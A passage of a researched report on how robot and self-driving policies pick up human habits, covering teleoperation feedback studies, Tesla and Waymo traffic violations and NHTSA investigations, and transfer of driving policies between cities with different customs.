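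Developers can discard weak demonstrations afterwards, and Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) automate that step in *Quality over Quantity*. In *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues at Siemens (2026) instead try to improve the next recording by giving operators written advice after each attempt. Their operators controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid through a hand-tracking headset.

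Their system works in three steps:

1. A model that reads images and text looks at the video every 2.5 seconds. It estimates which part of the task the robot is doing and how far along it is, and it flags backtracking.
2. Other software measures how often commands come close to their limits, how jerky the motion is, how often the gripper opens and closes, and how long the robot stands nearly still. It combines these four measures into a score from 0 to 10.
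3. A language model turns the results into advice on what went wrong, when it happened and what to change.

In one case, the robot successfully passed an object from one hand to the other, but with both arms almost fully extended. A reviewer watching only the outcome could have missed this. In other episodes, the advice was to hold the object at its far edge to leave room for the receiving hand.

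The researchers first compared the system with expert review on 100 episodes, 28 of which the expert had judged to be failures. The system caught 24 of the failures and wrongly rejected two good episodes. Keeping only the episodes it passed would have reduced the share of failures from 28 per cent to about 5 per cent. But the system was slower than the expert. It took 43 seconds after each episode, or about 20 if it began during the recording, while the expert needed 15.

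They then tried the feedback on three novices. All three did a handover task, and only the third received advice on it.

| Handover task | Operator 1, no advice | Operator 2, no advice | Operator 3, advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 67% | 53% | 87% |
| Major errors per episode | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Quality score (out of 10) | 8.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| Completion time | 45.4 s | 71.8 s | 51.0 s |

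The third operator did best on everything except speed. Because only one person received advice, the difference could easily reflect natural ability. The same system also produced the advice and the quality score, so part of the gain may come from the operator learning what the system scores highly. Narayanan and colleagues call the study exploratory, and they did not train a policy on the recordings, so it is not known whether the advice leads to better robots.

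The system uses a small set of expert demonstrations as its standard and to set the threshold for each measure. This kind of feedback should make operators work more alike. That helps when the experts are careful, but a shortcut in their demonstrations would become part of the standard for everyone else.

### Clumsiness and conduct

Most of the faults in these studies are clumsiness. The operator tried to do what the task's owner wanted and did it badly, or the equipment got in the way. Conduct has a moral side when an operator skips a precaution at someone else's risk or expense. Examples are forcing a stuck drawer, putting away a glass without checking it for cracks, and swinging an arm quickly past a colleague.

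A shortcut and an effect of the equipment can look identical in a log. A force of 120 newtons at a door may mean that the company chose stiff control, that the operator misjudged the hinge, or that the operator pushed through resistance to save time. Comparing the same operator's recordings under different conditions would help distinguish these causes. If the force falls when the company switches to compliant control, the equipment was probably responsible. If it rises late in the shift on days when the operator is behind target, a shortcut is more likely.

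There is little direct evidence that robot policies have copied the second kind of conduct. The closest result is from the hidden-block experiment, where policies learned to skip looking for the block, as their operators had, but this endangered nobody. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* measured contact force only while people were controlling the robots, so it can't show whether a policy trained on forceful demonstrations would push as hard.

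There is good reason to expect a policy to copy forced door openings from its demonstrations. Under stiff control, a teleoperator makes the robot push hard by commanding a position beyond the point of contact. That position is part of the route, and the policies in the detour experiment mostly kept the demonstrated route, though they partly smoothed away brief jolts. A simple, direct test would be to repeat that experiment with forced door openings in place of detours and measure how hard each policy pulls.

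Efficiency scores could make this problem worse. One of the four measures used by Narayanan and colleagues is the share of time the robot spends nearly still. Stopping the arm while a colleague reaches across the table would raise that share just as hesitating would. None of the four covers contact force or distance from people, so an operator could improve the score by waiting less, and passing closer to people would not lower it. The Maniformer team recommends judging demonstrations on path length, continuity and duration, but also says to keep movements made to observe a target or avoid an obstacle. Someone has to tell those movements apart from wasted ones, and the trajectory alone may not show the difference.

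The question matters more when robots work near the public. Encord's practice kitchen is controlled, but the robot dogs in Compton's report were to walk San Francisco's streets with operators who might be new to robotics. Operators may also be far from the people around the robot. The Miami Herald reports that Gatsby, a cleaning service, had a person in Mexico control a humanoid robot in a US home. A remote operator can't be hit by the robot's arm and may not see who else is in the room, so they have less reason to avoid fast movements than a cleaner standing there would. Companies also plan to have remote staff step in when deployed robots get stuck, which would add corrections from live work to the recordings made in practice rooms.

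## Have cars learned to break traffic rules from human drivers?

Cars have probably learned from human drivers to break the rules at stop signs, although the evidence comes from one filmed drive and the remarks of two Tesla executives. For most other known violations, a company decision or a malfunction explains the facts at least as well, or the company has not released the records needed to identify the cause. Cars still provide better evidence than manipulation robots because they break rules on public roads, where passengers film them and regulators can demand the logs.

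### Three explanations for a violation

A car may break a traffic rule because its policy learned the habit from human drivers, because the company chose that behavior, or because of an error. The company can make that choice in code, in a setting or in an instruction to staff. The error can be misreading the road or planning a bad path after reading it correctly.

| What an investigator checks | Learned habit | Company's choice | Error |
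|---|---|---|---|
| What the car detected | The sign or light, correctly | The sign or light, correctly | Often the wrong thing, or nothing |
| What people do in the same spot | Much the same | Perhaps the same | Rarely the same |
| How the conduct varies | As it does among people | With conditions the company set | With glare, odd layouts or faulty maps |
| What makes it stop | Different training examples | A changed setting or instruction | A repair to detection or planning |

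Retraining is the most decisive test, but only the company can do it. Its engineers would remove the rolling stops from the training data, train the policy again and count full stops at the same signs. Outsiders can compare how often the cars and human drivers roll through stop signs at different junctions. Suppose nine in ten drivers roll through a junction with a clear view, but only two in ten roll through one where a hedge hides the side road. A policy that had copied them should show a similar gap. If the car was missing signs instead, its failures would depend on how visible the signs were.

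More than one explanation can apply to the same violation. A policy may learn to speed from human drivers and keep speeding because the company's engineers noticed and decided to leave it alone. A company can also pick training examples that teach the violation it wants.

### A programmed rolling stop

On 20 October 2020, Tesla released software that let some of its cars roll through all-way stops, which are junctions with a stop sign on every approach. The feature belonged to the test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), known as FSD Beta. Tesla later described it in a recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car would roll through only if it met seven conditions:

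- The owner had enabled the feature in the settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- It had enough visibility on the approach.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

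This feature isn't evidence that cars learned to break rules from human drivers, because engineers wrote the rule. The maximum speed of 5.6 mph also appears to be an engineer's choice, since it converts to a round 2.5 metres per second. The conditions still express a value, because Tesla accepted less time to react in exchange for a shorter wait only where it judged the risk to be low. Its engineers may have had human drivers in mind, but the filing gives no reason for the feature.

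Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and, the day after the second meeting, decided to recall 53,822 cars. The company knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "there were no safety issues" (Claims Journal, 2022). By his account, the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear, though the limit in the filing was nearly three times that speed.

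Tesla disabled the feature with a software update. According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, later releases would not contain it. But incomplete stops continued. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta. Fortune (2023) listed failing to stop completely among the problems, along with driving straight from a turn-only lane.

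By early 2023, Tesla had removed the programmed permission for rolling stops but had not yet moved to a planner that learned from human driving. A rolling stop at that time was therefore more likely to come from an error or a badly tuned threshold than from a copied habit. A roadside observer could have seen much the same rolling stop in 2021, when the cause was the programmed permission.

### The version 12 demonstration

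In August 2023, Musk live-streamed a drive through Palo Alto, California, in a Model S running an unreleased version 12 of the software (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*). He said that version 11 had contained more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code and that version 12 had almost none. Engineers had not written any code to make the car stop at stop signs. The software had learned to drive from video recorded by Tesla cars.

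At one junction, the car slowed for a stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team and was also in the car, said that in data Tesla had analysed, only 0.5 per cent of people fully stopped at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

This is much better evidence of a learned habit than the recalled feature is. The car probably detected the sign, since it slowed there. Its planner had learned from people who, if Elluswamy was right, nearly always slow down without fully stopping. Musk's account also suggests that Tesla had to change the training to get full stops, as an engineer would expect with a copied habit. The extra training evidently had not worked everywhere.

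But it was a single junction, and Tesla did not release a log of what the car had detected or planned, or stopping rates from before and after the extra training. Some of the video may also have come from cars driven by Tesla's earlier software, possibly with the rolling-stop feature on, so part of the habit may have come from the company's own code.

The 0.5 per cent figure is also hard to assess, because Kothari doesn't give the sample size, the location or the speed below which a car counted as stopped. Many more drivers would count as having stopped under the 5 km/h threshold in Yaak's example search. A low figure also suited Tesla, which had already recalled one rolling-stop feature and was explaining why its new software had to drive less like people.

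Later in the same drive, the car almost went through a red light before Musk intervened. People seldom set off through a red light they can see, so this was more likely an error than something learned from the drivers in the data. A single policy can therefore produce a violation that looks learned and another that looks like a malfunction within 45 minutes.

Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach*, a report on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, also describes Tesla's training plans. By early 2023, the network had analysed 10 million clips from the best drivers available to Tesla. Musk told staff to train it on what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Such a driver pleases passengers, who may care more about a smooth, prompt journey than about a full stop at an empty junction. Training on good drivers can therefore preserve a habit of breaking a rule if the drivers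 were chosen for something other than following it.

Dhaval Shroff, who worked on the system, showed Musk how it steered around bins, fallen cones and debris, even when that meant breaking some rules. Most people would want a car to cross a line to avoid a fallen bin, so Tesla might not want a policy that learned only from lawful driving. Teslarati adds that a US safety agency was studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to copy human habits such as creeping through stop signs.

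### Instructions to the people who label video

Tesla also employs people to label driving clips, and the instructions they receive can lead the system to break rules in ways it didn't learn from drivers. In 2024, Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former Tesla labelers. Seven described a sometimes relaxed approach to traffic rules, according to the passage quoted in Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs*. Some said they were told to ignore "No Turn on Red" and "No U-Turn" signs, which meant they would not train the system to obey them.

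InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* quotes one former worker who thought the aim was for the car to drive like a person, "not a robot that's just following the rules". This was the worker's interpretation, and the article includes no response from Tesla.

American drivers may generally turn right at a red light after stopping, unless a sign forbids it, so clips from customers' cars must contain many lawful turns on red. If the company tells labellers to leave out the signs that forbid the turn, the system has less to distinguish those junctions from others, and it may turn there too. The violation would then result from the company's choice about training, even though the car learned the turn from people who mostly made it legally.

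None of the workers could see the whole system, and the interviews contain no count of illegal turns. Ordinary labelling mistakes could also have contributed. One workflow could include clips from several countries, so workers had to keep track of different road rules. Some said they could lose their jobs for falling five minutes short of a daily minimum of five to seven hours' work. A worker under that pressure might apply the wrong country's rule, without anyone having decided that the car should break the local one.

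In May 2026, Reuters published interviews with nine former Tesla labellers and a former self-driving engineer. At least five of the labellers had routinely seen clips of Teslas speeding with FSD on, according to The Next Web's *The people who trained Tesla’s self-driving AI won’t ride in it* (2026). Engineers and managers treated the speeding as a low priority and gave more attention to unusual road layouts and rare lighting. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

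If this account is right, Tesla chose to do little about the speeding, but that does not explain how it began. The policy could have learned it from human drivers, or a company setting could have allowed it. The labellers' accounts are also weak evidence of how common speeding was, because their job was to review footage and correct past mistakes, so they would have seen more bad driving than an ordinary passenger.

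Tesla's data trainers marked incidents as good or bad, according to Star-Telegram's *Former Tesla AI data trainers deliver crucial message on robotaxis*, so they also helped set the standard for the car's driving. A manager who tolerated moderate speeding could pass that tolerance on through the labels. Two former trainers said that updates improved some driving behaviours and worsened others, which makes it harder to tell what caused a change in the car's driving. If rolling stops became rarer after Tesla changed the stop-sign examples, another change in the same update might have been responsible.

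NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a newer allegation, made in a petition, that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA opened the petition on 9 October only to decide whether the claim deserved an investigation. The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles, and the petitioner supplied three links to video. A robotaxi has no owner who could have chosen a higher speed, but the cars might have missed the signs or misjudged the zone's hours.

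### Stop signs on European test routes

Tesla also tested FSD on fixed routes in six major European cities, as part of its evidence for regulators there. The system handled stop signs successfully 2,516 times out of 2,707 (92.9 per cent), and the safety driver took over in the other 191 cases. This success rate was among the lowest in the table of driving situations.

A takeover at a stop sign doesn't show that the car was about to roll through it. The driver may have worried about late braking, an approaching car or a sign the system seemed to have missed. The absence of a takeover doesn't prove that the car stopped fully either, since a safety driver who thought a slow roll was harmless might have let it continue.

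The result is still hard to explain if the policy simply copied the drivers Elluswamy described. If the car had come to a full stop as rarely as they did, and the safety driver had intervened whenever it didn't, the pass rate would have been about 0.5 per cent. Either the car stopped fully at most signs, perhaps because of the extra training, or the safety drivers accepted many incomplete stops. Speed traces from the 2,516 passes would show which explanation is right.

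Because the cars drove fixed routes, they met the same signs repeatedly, and a few awkward junctions could account for many of the 191 takeovers. Poor detection would be the likely cause if the failures clustered at signs hidden by trees, for instance, but a learned habit would be more plausible if they were most common at open junctions with little traffic, where people also tend to roll through.

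### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA opened an investigation (PE25012) into traffic violations by Tesla's FSD on 7 October 2025. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 reports at the start of the investigation, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. The reports came from complaints, the media and the crash reports that NHTSA requires from manufacturers.

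| Alleged violation | Complaints | Manufacturer crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop or stay stopped at a red light, or misreading it | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some reports alleged more than one violation, so the rows overlap. By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, or 80 in all, which is about one for every 36,000 cars. That rate is a poor measure of how often the cars break rules, because most violations cause no crash and many drivers never complain.

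At least some of the cars that crashed after entering on red appear to have stopped completely first. Drivers who have waited at a red light rarely go straight on before it changes, so the cars are unlikely to have copied a common human habit. They may have applied the next lane's green signal to themselves. They may also have learned to set off when neighbouring cars do, a copied cue of the kind de Haan and colleagues described. Several complainants alleged that the car's screen had shown the wrong signal, which would suggest a perception error in those cases.

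The location of some incidents also suggests an error. Several happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to address the problem there. A habit learned from drivers across the country should appear at many similar junctions, so repeated failures at one are more likely to come from its layout, its signals or the map.

Imitation could better explain why cars go straight from a turn lane, since people do this to skip a queue or because they noticed the arrow too late. But software can evidently make this mistake without copying anyone, because the February 2023 recall listed the same fault when Tesla's planner was still largely hand-written.

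NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for evidence that could distinguish between some of these explanations. For each crash, Tesla had to provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It also had to report what the system had perceived, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, what path the system had planned, and how the driver had used the steering and pedals.

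Such a timeline can expose a perception error. But if the system read the light correctly and planned to go anyway, NHTSA would also need to know what was in the training examples to find out why. NHTSA did not ask for those examples in any of its eleven numbered requests, although in one it asked for the reasons behind every relevant software change.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA were originally due on 19 January 2026. A week before the deadline, Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could process about 300 a day (NHTSA, 2026). It had found the records by searching for words associated with traffic violations, and many were irrelevant. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 17 April to finish the crash timelines.

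At the start of September 2026, NHTSA's Tesla investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and had not led to a recall, according to *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网). The article also says investigators believed that cars that stopped and then entered the intersection on red had probably made a wrong decision rather than missed the light. NHTSA's opening document notes the stops but does not draw that conclusion.

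In October 2024, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into how FSD handles reduced visibility, such as sun glare or fog, and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage. The nine crashes in that investigation, one of them fatal, do not belong in the count for PE25012. They are also weak evidence about habits learned from drivers, because they concern what the cameras could see.

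### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo deliberately made its cars drive more assertively. In 2025, Chris Ludwick, a product director at the company, described the aim as "confidently assertive" driving and said it was necessary for expanding in San Francisco's busy traffic. Waymo had found that overly passive cars can disrupt traffic. Human driving customs were one reason for the change, but Waymo decided how closely its cars would follow them. Much assertive driving is legal, such as taking one's turn promptly at an all-way stop.

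In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped an empty Waymo after they saw it make an illegal U-turn. They had no driver to ticket, so they reported the incident to the company as a glitch. Waymo said that it designs its system to respect the rules of the road and that it was investigating. One U-turn, without the car's log, isn't enough to tell whether the car had learned to make illegal turns from human drivers, missed a sign or used an outdated map.

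In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because the cars could drive past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing or stop arms out. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 such incidents since the start of the school year. Waymo treated the behavior as a fault, but the district reported further cases after a software update meant to prevent them. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, so the cars could have learned this from them. But Waymo had no apparent reason to want the behavior, and stopped buses are difficult for software because the car must notice a small sign or light and then keep waiting.

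Parking violations are different because Waymo has explained why it sometimes accepts them. Its cars received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, for offences such as blocking traffic and ignoring street-cleaning hours. The company said a car may stop briefly in a commercial loading zone when the alternatives are a congested main road or a spot far from the passenger's destination. Delivery drivers make similar decisions, and Waymo's cars might have learned the practice from people. But given the company's statement, the simpler explanation is that Waymo chose to allow it, at least in loading zones.

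Waymo's cars commit these violations but also have a strong safety record. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, driven up to January 2025, with human crash rates in the same areas. They found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death. Those miles came before most of the reports of more assertive driving, so they can't show whether the new style is as safe as the old one. To find out, Waymo would need to compare crashes and near misses on the same streets before and after the change, because serious crashes alone are too rare to reveal a small difference quickly.

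## What happens when a policy meets different driving customs?

A policy trained in one city usually drives worse in another. Recent tests suggest that unfamiliar road layouts cause much of the drop, but these tests barely measure how well a car fits in with local customs. Developers have tried collecting local driving data, telling the policy which city it is in, and giving it the text of the local traffic code.

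### Law and custom

*Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of traffic laws that differ between cities. San Francisco follows the usual American rule that allows right turns on red, but New York City forbids them unless a sign permits one.

Custom covers what the law leaves open and what drivers do despite it. In the "Pittsburgh left", the first driver waiting to turn left goes as soon as the light turns green, and oncoming drivers hold back although they have priority. *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a policy from elsewhere would keep accelerating on green and then braking for the turning car. Law and custom can also affect the same manoeuvre, such as joining a roundabout, where the law decides who has priority and custom influences how small a gap a driver will take.

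Some customs vary little between regions, at least on average. In mid-2025, Tesla owners driving manually off the highway used the horn 8.99 times per 1,000 miles in North America and 8.97 times in Europe, though these averages can hide differences between countries. Tesla's system doesn't operate the horn, so it can't learn to honk from these drivers, but it still has to drive among people who honk.

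### Why pooled data blends places

Suppose a log contains 1,000 cases of a driver waiting to turn right at a red light, half from San Francisco and half from New York. The San Francisco drivers turn on red in 400 of their 500 cases, and the New York drivers in 10 of theirs. A policy whose inputs don't distinguish the two cities learns to turn on red 41 per cent of the time in both. That is about half as often as people do in San Francisco and 20 times as often as they do in New York.

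If the policy always takes the most common action, the mix of data determines which city's law the car follows. With the current mix, it waits in both cities. If 800 of the 1,000 cases came from San Francisco, turning would become the most common action, at 64 per cent, and the policy would break the law in New York every time.

A real policy has some clues to where it is, such as lane markings and the language on signs. These help with large differences, such as which side of the road to drive on. They help less with turning on red, because the turn is allowed at a junction with no sign in one city and prohibited in the other.

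Developers often pool driving data from many places. NVIDIA's *Which AV training datasets include driving footage from more than 20 countries* (2026) describes a dataset of 1,727 hours from 25 countries, an average of 69 hours each. Some Tesla labellers have handled clips from several countries in a single workflow. If one of them mixed up the countries' rules, the policy would be trained on a wrong label, even if it was also given the clip's location.

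### Local data at Waymo and Tesla

Waymo's *How we've built the World's Most Experienced Urban Driver* describes habits that the company's software learned during testing in San Francisco. Residents often drive slightly slower up steep hills, so Waymo's cars do the same when traffic allows. The cars also adjust where they wait before a turn based on where other drivers wait at that junction. Waymo argues that such details make its cars more predictable and help residents trust them.

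The company gives no measurements, and slowing uphill may not be a norm. Drivers may slow because their cars lose speed or because they can't see over the top. Copying them is harmless either way, but the example shows that software can learn a local pattern without anyone knowing the reason for it.

Tesla collects examples of local driving in Europe through a programme called Golden Manual. Trained staff drive manually to record high-quality, labelled data for Tesla's end-to-end system. They have driven 1,953,566 miles, which Tesla counts separately from the roughly 994,000 miles its staff have driven to test the system there.

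| Country | Golden Manual miles |
|---|---|
| Germany | 201,507 |
| United Kingdom | 182,600 |
| France | 159,764 |
| Netherlands | 95,019 |
| Spain | 90,489 |
| Italy | 83,898 |
| Switzerland | 57,735 |
| Finland | 37,772 |

These eight countries account for 47 per cent of the total, and other European countries account for the rest. Tesla's European customers drove about 4,600 miles by hand in 2025 for every mile driven in the Golden Manual programme.

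Trained staff drivers probably keep closer to the law than owners do, so their data should teach the policy local priority rules well but may contain few examples of the ways local drivers bend the rules. At least 9 per cent of the miles come from a country that drives on the left, so the policy has to work out the correct side from the road or from other location data.

### Bus lanes in European cities

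Tesla's route tests in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen give some idea of how well the system follows local rules. The system kept out of bus lanes in 1,234 of 1,329 tests (92.9 per cent), and the safety driver intervened in the rest. The daytime results come in six sets, apparently one for each city, and four of them include bus lanes.

| Daytime results | Bus lanes | Stop signs | Traffic lights |
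|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 100% | No tests | 95.9% |
| Second set | 100% | 91.8% | 97.0% |
| Fifth set | 98.4% | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| Sixth set | 80.1% | 88.1% | 99.4% |

The sixth set has the worst results for bus lanes and stop signs, but the best for traffic lights and a perfect score at roundabouts. The system therefore had trouble with particular rules or places rather than with that city in general.

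A single bus lane might explain most of the failures. The sixth set contains 291 bus-lane tests and 97 tests each of a bridge, a motorway entry and a motorway exit, which suggests that Tesla drove one route with three bus lanes 97 times. If all 58 bus-lane failures happened at one of those lanes, the safety driver had to intervene there on 60 per cent of runs. Unclear markings or restricted hours could cause this. The policy might also have learned to use bus lanes from drivers who do so, but that should cause failures in more than one lane.

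Tesla had not trained the system on these routes, so the results are a fairer test of how it handles unfamiliar places. By contrast, four former employees told Reuters that staff trained the software on specific hazards before robotaxi events, according to the Star-Telegram.

### Telling the policy where it is

Zhu and colleagues built a policy called AnyD that receives the name of the city as an input. It works in four steps:

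1. A network turns the front-camera image into 512 features, each of which responds to some visual pattern.
2. The system looks up a set of numbers it has learned for the city and uses them, together with the image, to weight the features. The same pattern can then matter more in one city than in another.
3. A planner uses the weighted features and the car's speed to predict a path for the next 2.5 seconds. It predicts one for each possible navigation command, such as "turn left".
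4. The car's current command selects the path.

Training adds two objectives to ordinary imitation. The first pushes the system's path for the correct command to be closer to the driver's path than its paths for other commands are. The second encourages the system to weight features similarly within a city and differently between cities.

Zhu and colleagues trained AnyD on public data from 11 cities. The average error in its predicted positions was 1.05 metres, compared with 1.16 for their own planner without the city input or the extra objectives. The city-based weighting alone reduced the error to 1.09. Adding the city name to the planner's other inputs reduced it only to 1.14.

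It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from learning local customs. The data came from three projects with different vehicles and cameras, each covering its own cities, so the city name also identified the cameras. An earlier planner with no city input did slightly better than AnyD in Pittsburgh and Singapore, the two places Zhu and colleagues chose to illustrate local driving. In their Pittsburgh example, AnyD gives way to a car making a Pittsburgh left, but this is a single case.

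In a simulator with left-hand traffic and behaviour that varied between towns, AnyD had a driving score of 0.50, against 0.36 for another planner. The score combines progress and rule-keeping. The planners differed in more than the city input, so the result doesn't isolate that input's effect.

### Giving the policy the traffic code

Li and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model, to correct a driving policy's plans without changing the policy itself. Their system, LLaDA, takes a plan in words, such as "turn right", and a description of the scene and anything unexpected, such as another driver honking. GPT-4 picks one or two keywords, and the software finds the paragraphs of the local driver handbook that contain them. GPT-4 then uses those paragraphs to revise the plan. For example, when a car from San Francisco is about to turn right on red in New York, GPT-4 changes the plan to waiting.

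The LLaDA paper tested this on recorded driving by giving LLaDA's advice to a planner trained on Singapore data and used in Boston. The planner's average error over three seconds fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and the share of predicted positions that overlapped another object fell from 0.58 to 0.56 per cent. These gains are tiny, although few of the recorded scenes may have depended on a rule that differs between the two cities. LLaDA was too slow at the time to run while a car was driving.

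LLaDA can find the right paragraph of the law and still give the wrong advice. When an ambulance approached from behind on a German motorway, LLaDA recommended moving to the right, but German law requires drivers in the left-hand lane to move left, so that a corridor opens between them and the other lanes.

A driver's handbook contains few customs. It won't include the Pittsburgh left, for example, which contradicts the written rule. Honking could signal that the car has broken a local expectation, but the system would still have to infer which one.

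### Tests between countries since 2025

Researchers have recently tested transfer between countries more strictly. *CityGen* (2026) points out that the standard test on nuScenes, a public dataset from Boston and Singapore, uses data from both cities for both training and testing. A policy can therefore score well without being tested in a new place.

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to copy Boston drivers and tested it in a simulation of Singapore. They then trained it further by self-play on Singapore's map, with rewards much like those of Cornelisse and colleagues and a penalty for departing from the Boston style. They used Singapore's speed limits and traffic density, but no recordings of its drivers.

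| Policy tested in Singapore | Runs that reached the goal | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Copied Boston drivers | 42% | 0.68 |
| Copied Singapore drivers | 55% | 0.70 |
| Copied Boston drivers, then practised on Singapore's map | 87–94% | 0.76–0.77 |

Even the policy that copied Singapore drivers failed in 45 per cent of runs, so the first policy's Boston training explains only a small part of its failures. That policy left the road in 36 per cent of runs and hit another vehicle in about 4 per cent. Practice on the local map nearly eliminated both problems, which suggests that road layout was the main difficulty.

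The test could not show how well the policy drove among local drivers, because the same policy controlled every moving car. The realism score compares the cars' movements with those of real Singapore drivers, so it reflects some local habits, but it doesn't directly measure honking or courtesy gestures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map can't fully capture local driving culture.

In one run of their test in the other direction, a policy that had copied Singapore drivers kept to the left in Boston and caused a head-on collision within four seconds. *TerraZero* (2026) reports a different result for policies trained by self-play without human examples. One that had seen only maps of American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, and one whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. These policies seem to have learned to follow the direction of the lane, whereas the one that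 copied people had learned to stay on the left.

Results can also vary a lot within one city. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested a planner trained only in Boston. Its average error was 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate was 0.51 per cent in the Holland Village district and 0.10 per cent in Queenstown. Both districts have the same traffic law, so the law can't explain the gap. Letting the planner adapt as it drove reduced the error in all three districts, but the error stayed well above the Boston level.

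A policy's caution may carry over to different driving customs better than its accuracy does. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) ranked a handful of policies by how much time they left before a possible collision with a pedestrian. The order was similar in left-hand and right-hand traffic, with a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is weak evidence because there were so few policies, but it is what we would expect if the margin were a stable value embedded in each policy.

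The London developer Wayve needed 500 hours of American driving data to bring its British-trained model to a similar standard in the United States, according to UKTN (2025). The model learned American behaviours such as turning right on red, and Wayve reports that training on British, American and German data together improved it more in every region than training on local data alone (Autonomous Vehicle International). Wayve also says performance in Japan doubled within a month when local recordings made up 1 per cent of the data (EVMagz).

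Pooling driving data from several countries can improve a model's overall performance even if the model mixes up some local rules. Most driving skills, such as keeping a safe distance, are useful everywhere, so data from abroad improves them. Wayve's figures measure overall performance, so they don't show whether the model sometimes applies one country's rule in another.

### Should a car adopt local customs?

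Li and colleagues argue that a car that ignores local norms can surprise and endanger other drivers. They cite studies showing that tourists are more likely to have accidents. But tourists also drive on unfamiliar roads, often in unfamiliar cars, so their accidents are only partly evidence about customs.

The main objection to adopting customs is that a fleet can entrench bad ones. People's habits change as police enforce rules and new drivers learn, but a policy keeps the habits in its training data until the company retrains it. Meanwhile, its cars become part of the traffic that other people get used to. If the company later trains on recordings of that traffic, the custom will look even more common.

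Fleets could also spread good customs, since local norms affect how people cross. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) accounts for this by adapting simulated pedestrians to traffic in which drivers give way more readily. If robotaxis reliably gave way, real pedestrians might come to expect it of every car.

Developers can avoid part of this dispute by training a car to expect a custom without following it. In Pittsburgh, a car can let an oncoming driver turn left first, but still wait for oncoming traffic when it turns left itself. It needs to predict what local drivers will do, which it can learn from recordings of them.

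Waiting can still confuse people. An oncoming driver may hold back for a robotaxi that is waiting to turn left, and then neither car moves. But the robotaxi has good reason to wait, because the delay is only a few seconds and a Pittsburgh left may cut across a street that pedestrians have just begun to cross. The choice is harder when following the rule may add danger, such as keeping to the speed limit when all the surrounding traffic is speeding.

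## Should a car speed when the surrounding traffic does?

Research on crashes gives little support for letting a car speed just because the cars around it do. The case for matching traffic is stronger when the car has misread the limit and would otherwise drive very slowly on a fast road. European regulators have argued over both situations since Tesla asked them to approve Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which it now sells in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving.

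### Two ways to exceed the limit

The European version has two functions that can take the car above the speed limit. They differ in who makes the decision.

Contextual Max Speed automatically adapts the car's speed to other traffic when the detected speed limit is uncertain or inaccurate, according to Finland's transport regulator, Traficom (2026). In a broader request to regulators, Tesla asks for the car to be allowed to drive "the appropriate speed for the surrounding traffic conditions" in certain cases, even above the detected limit. That wording would also cover cases where the car has read the limit correctly and the surrounding traffic is exceeding it.

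The driver chooses the Speed Offset, which could be set as high as 50 per cent above the detected limit when the Netherlands approved the system. The offset raises the car's maximum speed, but the car still adapts to the situation instead of holding that speed constantly as it would with cruise control. Traficom adds that on Finnish motorways the system can't exceed the national maximum of 120 km/h.

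The offset lets the owner decide how to weigh saving time against obeying the law, while contextual speed leaves that decision largely to nearby drivers, because the car follows them. In its American software, Tesla now makes more of the decision itself. An Electrek columnist complains that version 14 replaced the number drivers set themselves with fixed profiles, which run from Sloth to Mad Max. The columnist doesn't object to speeding with traffic, and thinks nobody wants a robot doing exactly 50 while everyone else does 60.

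### From Dutch approval to a possible vote

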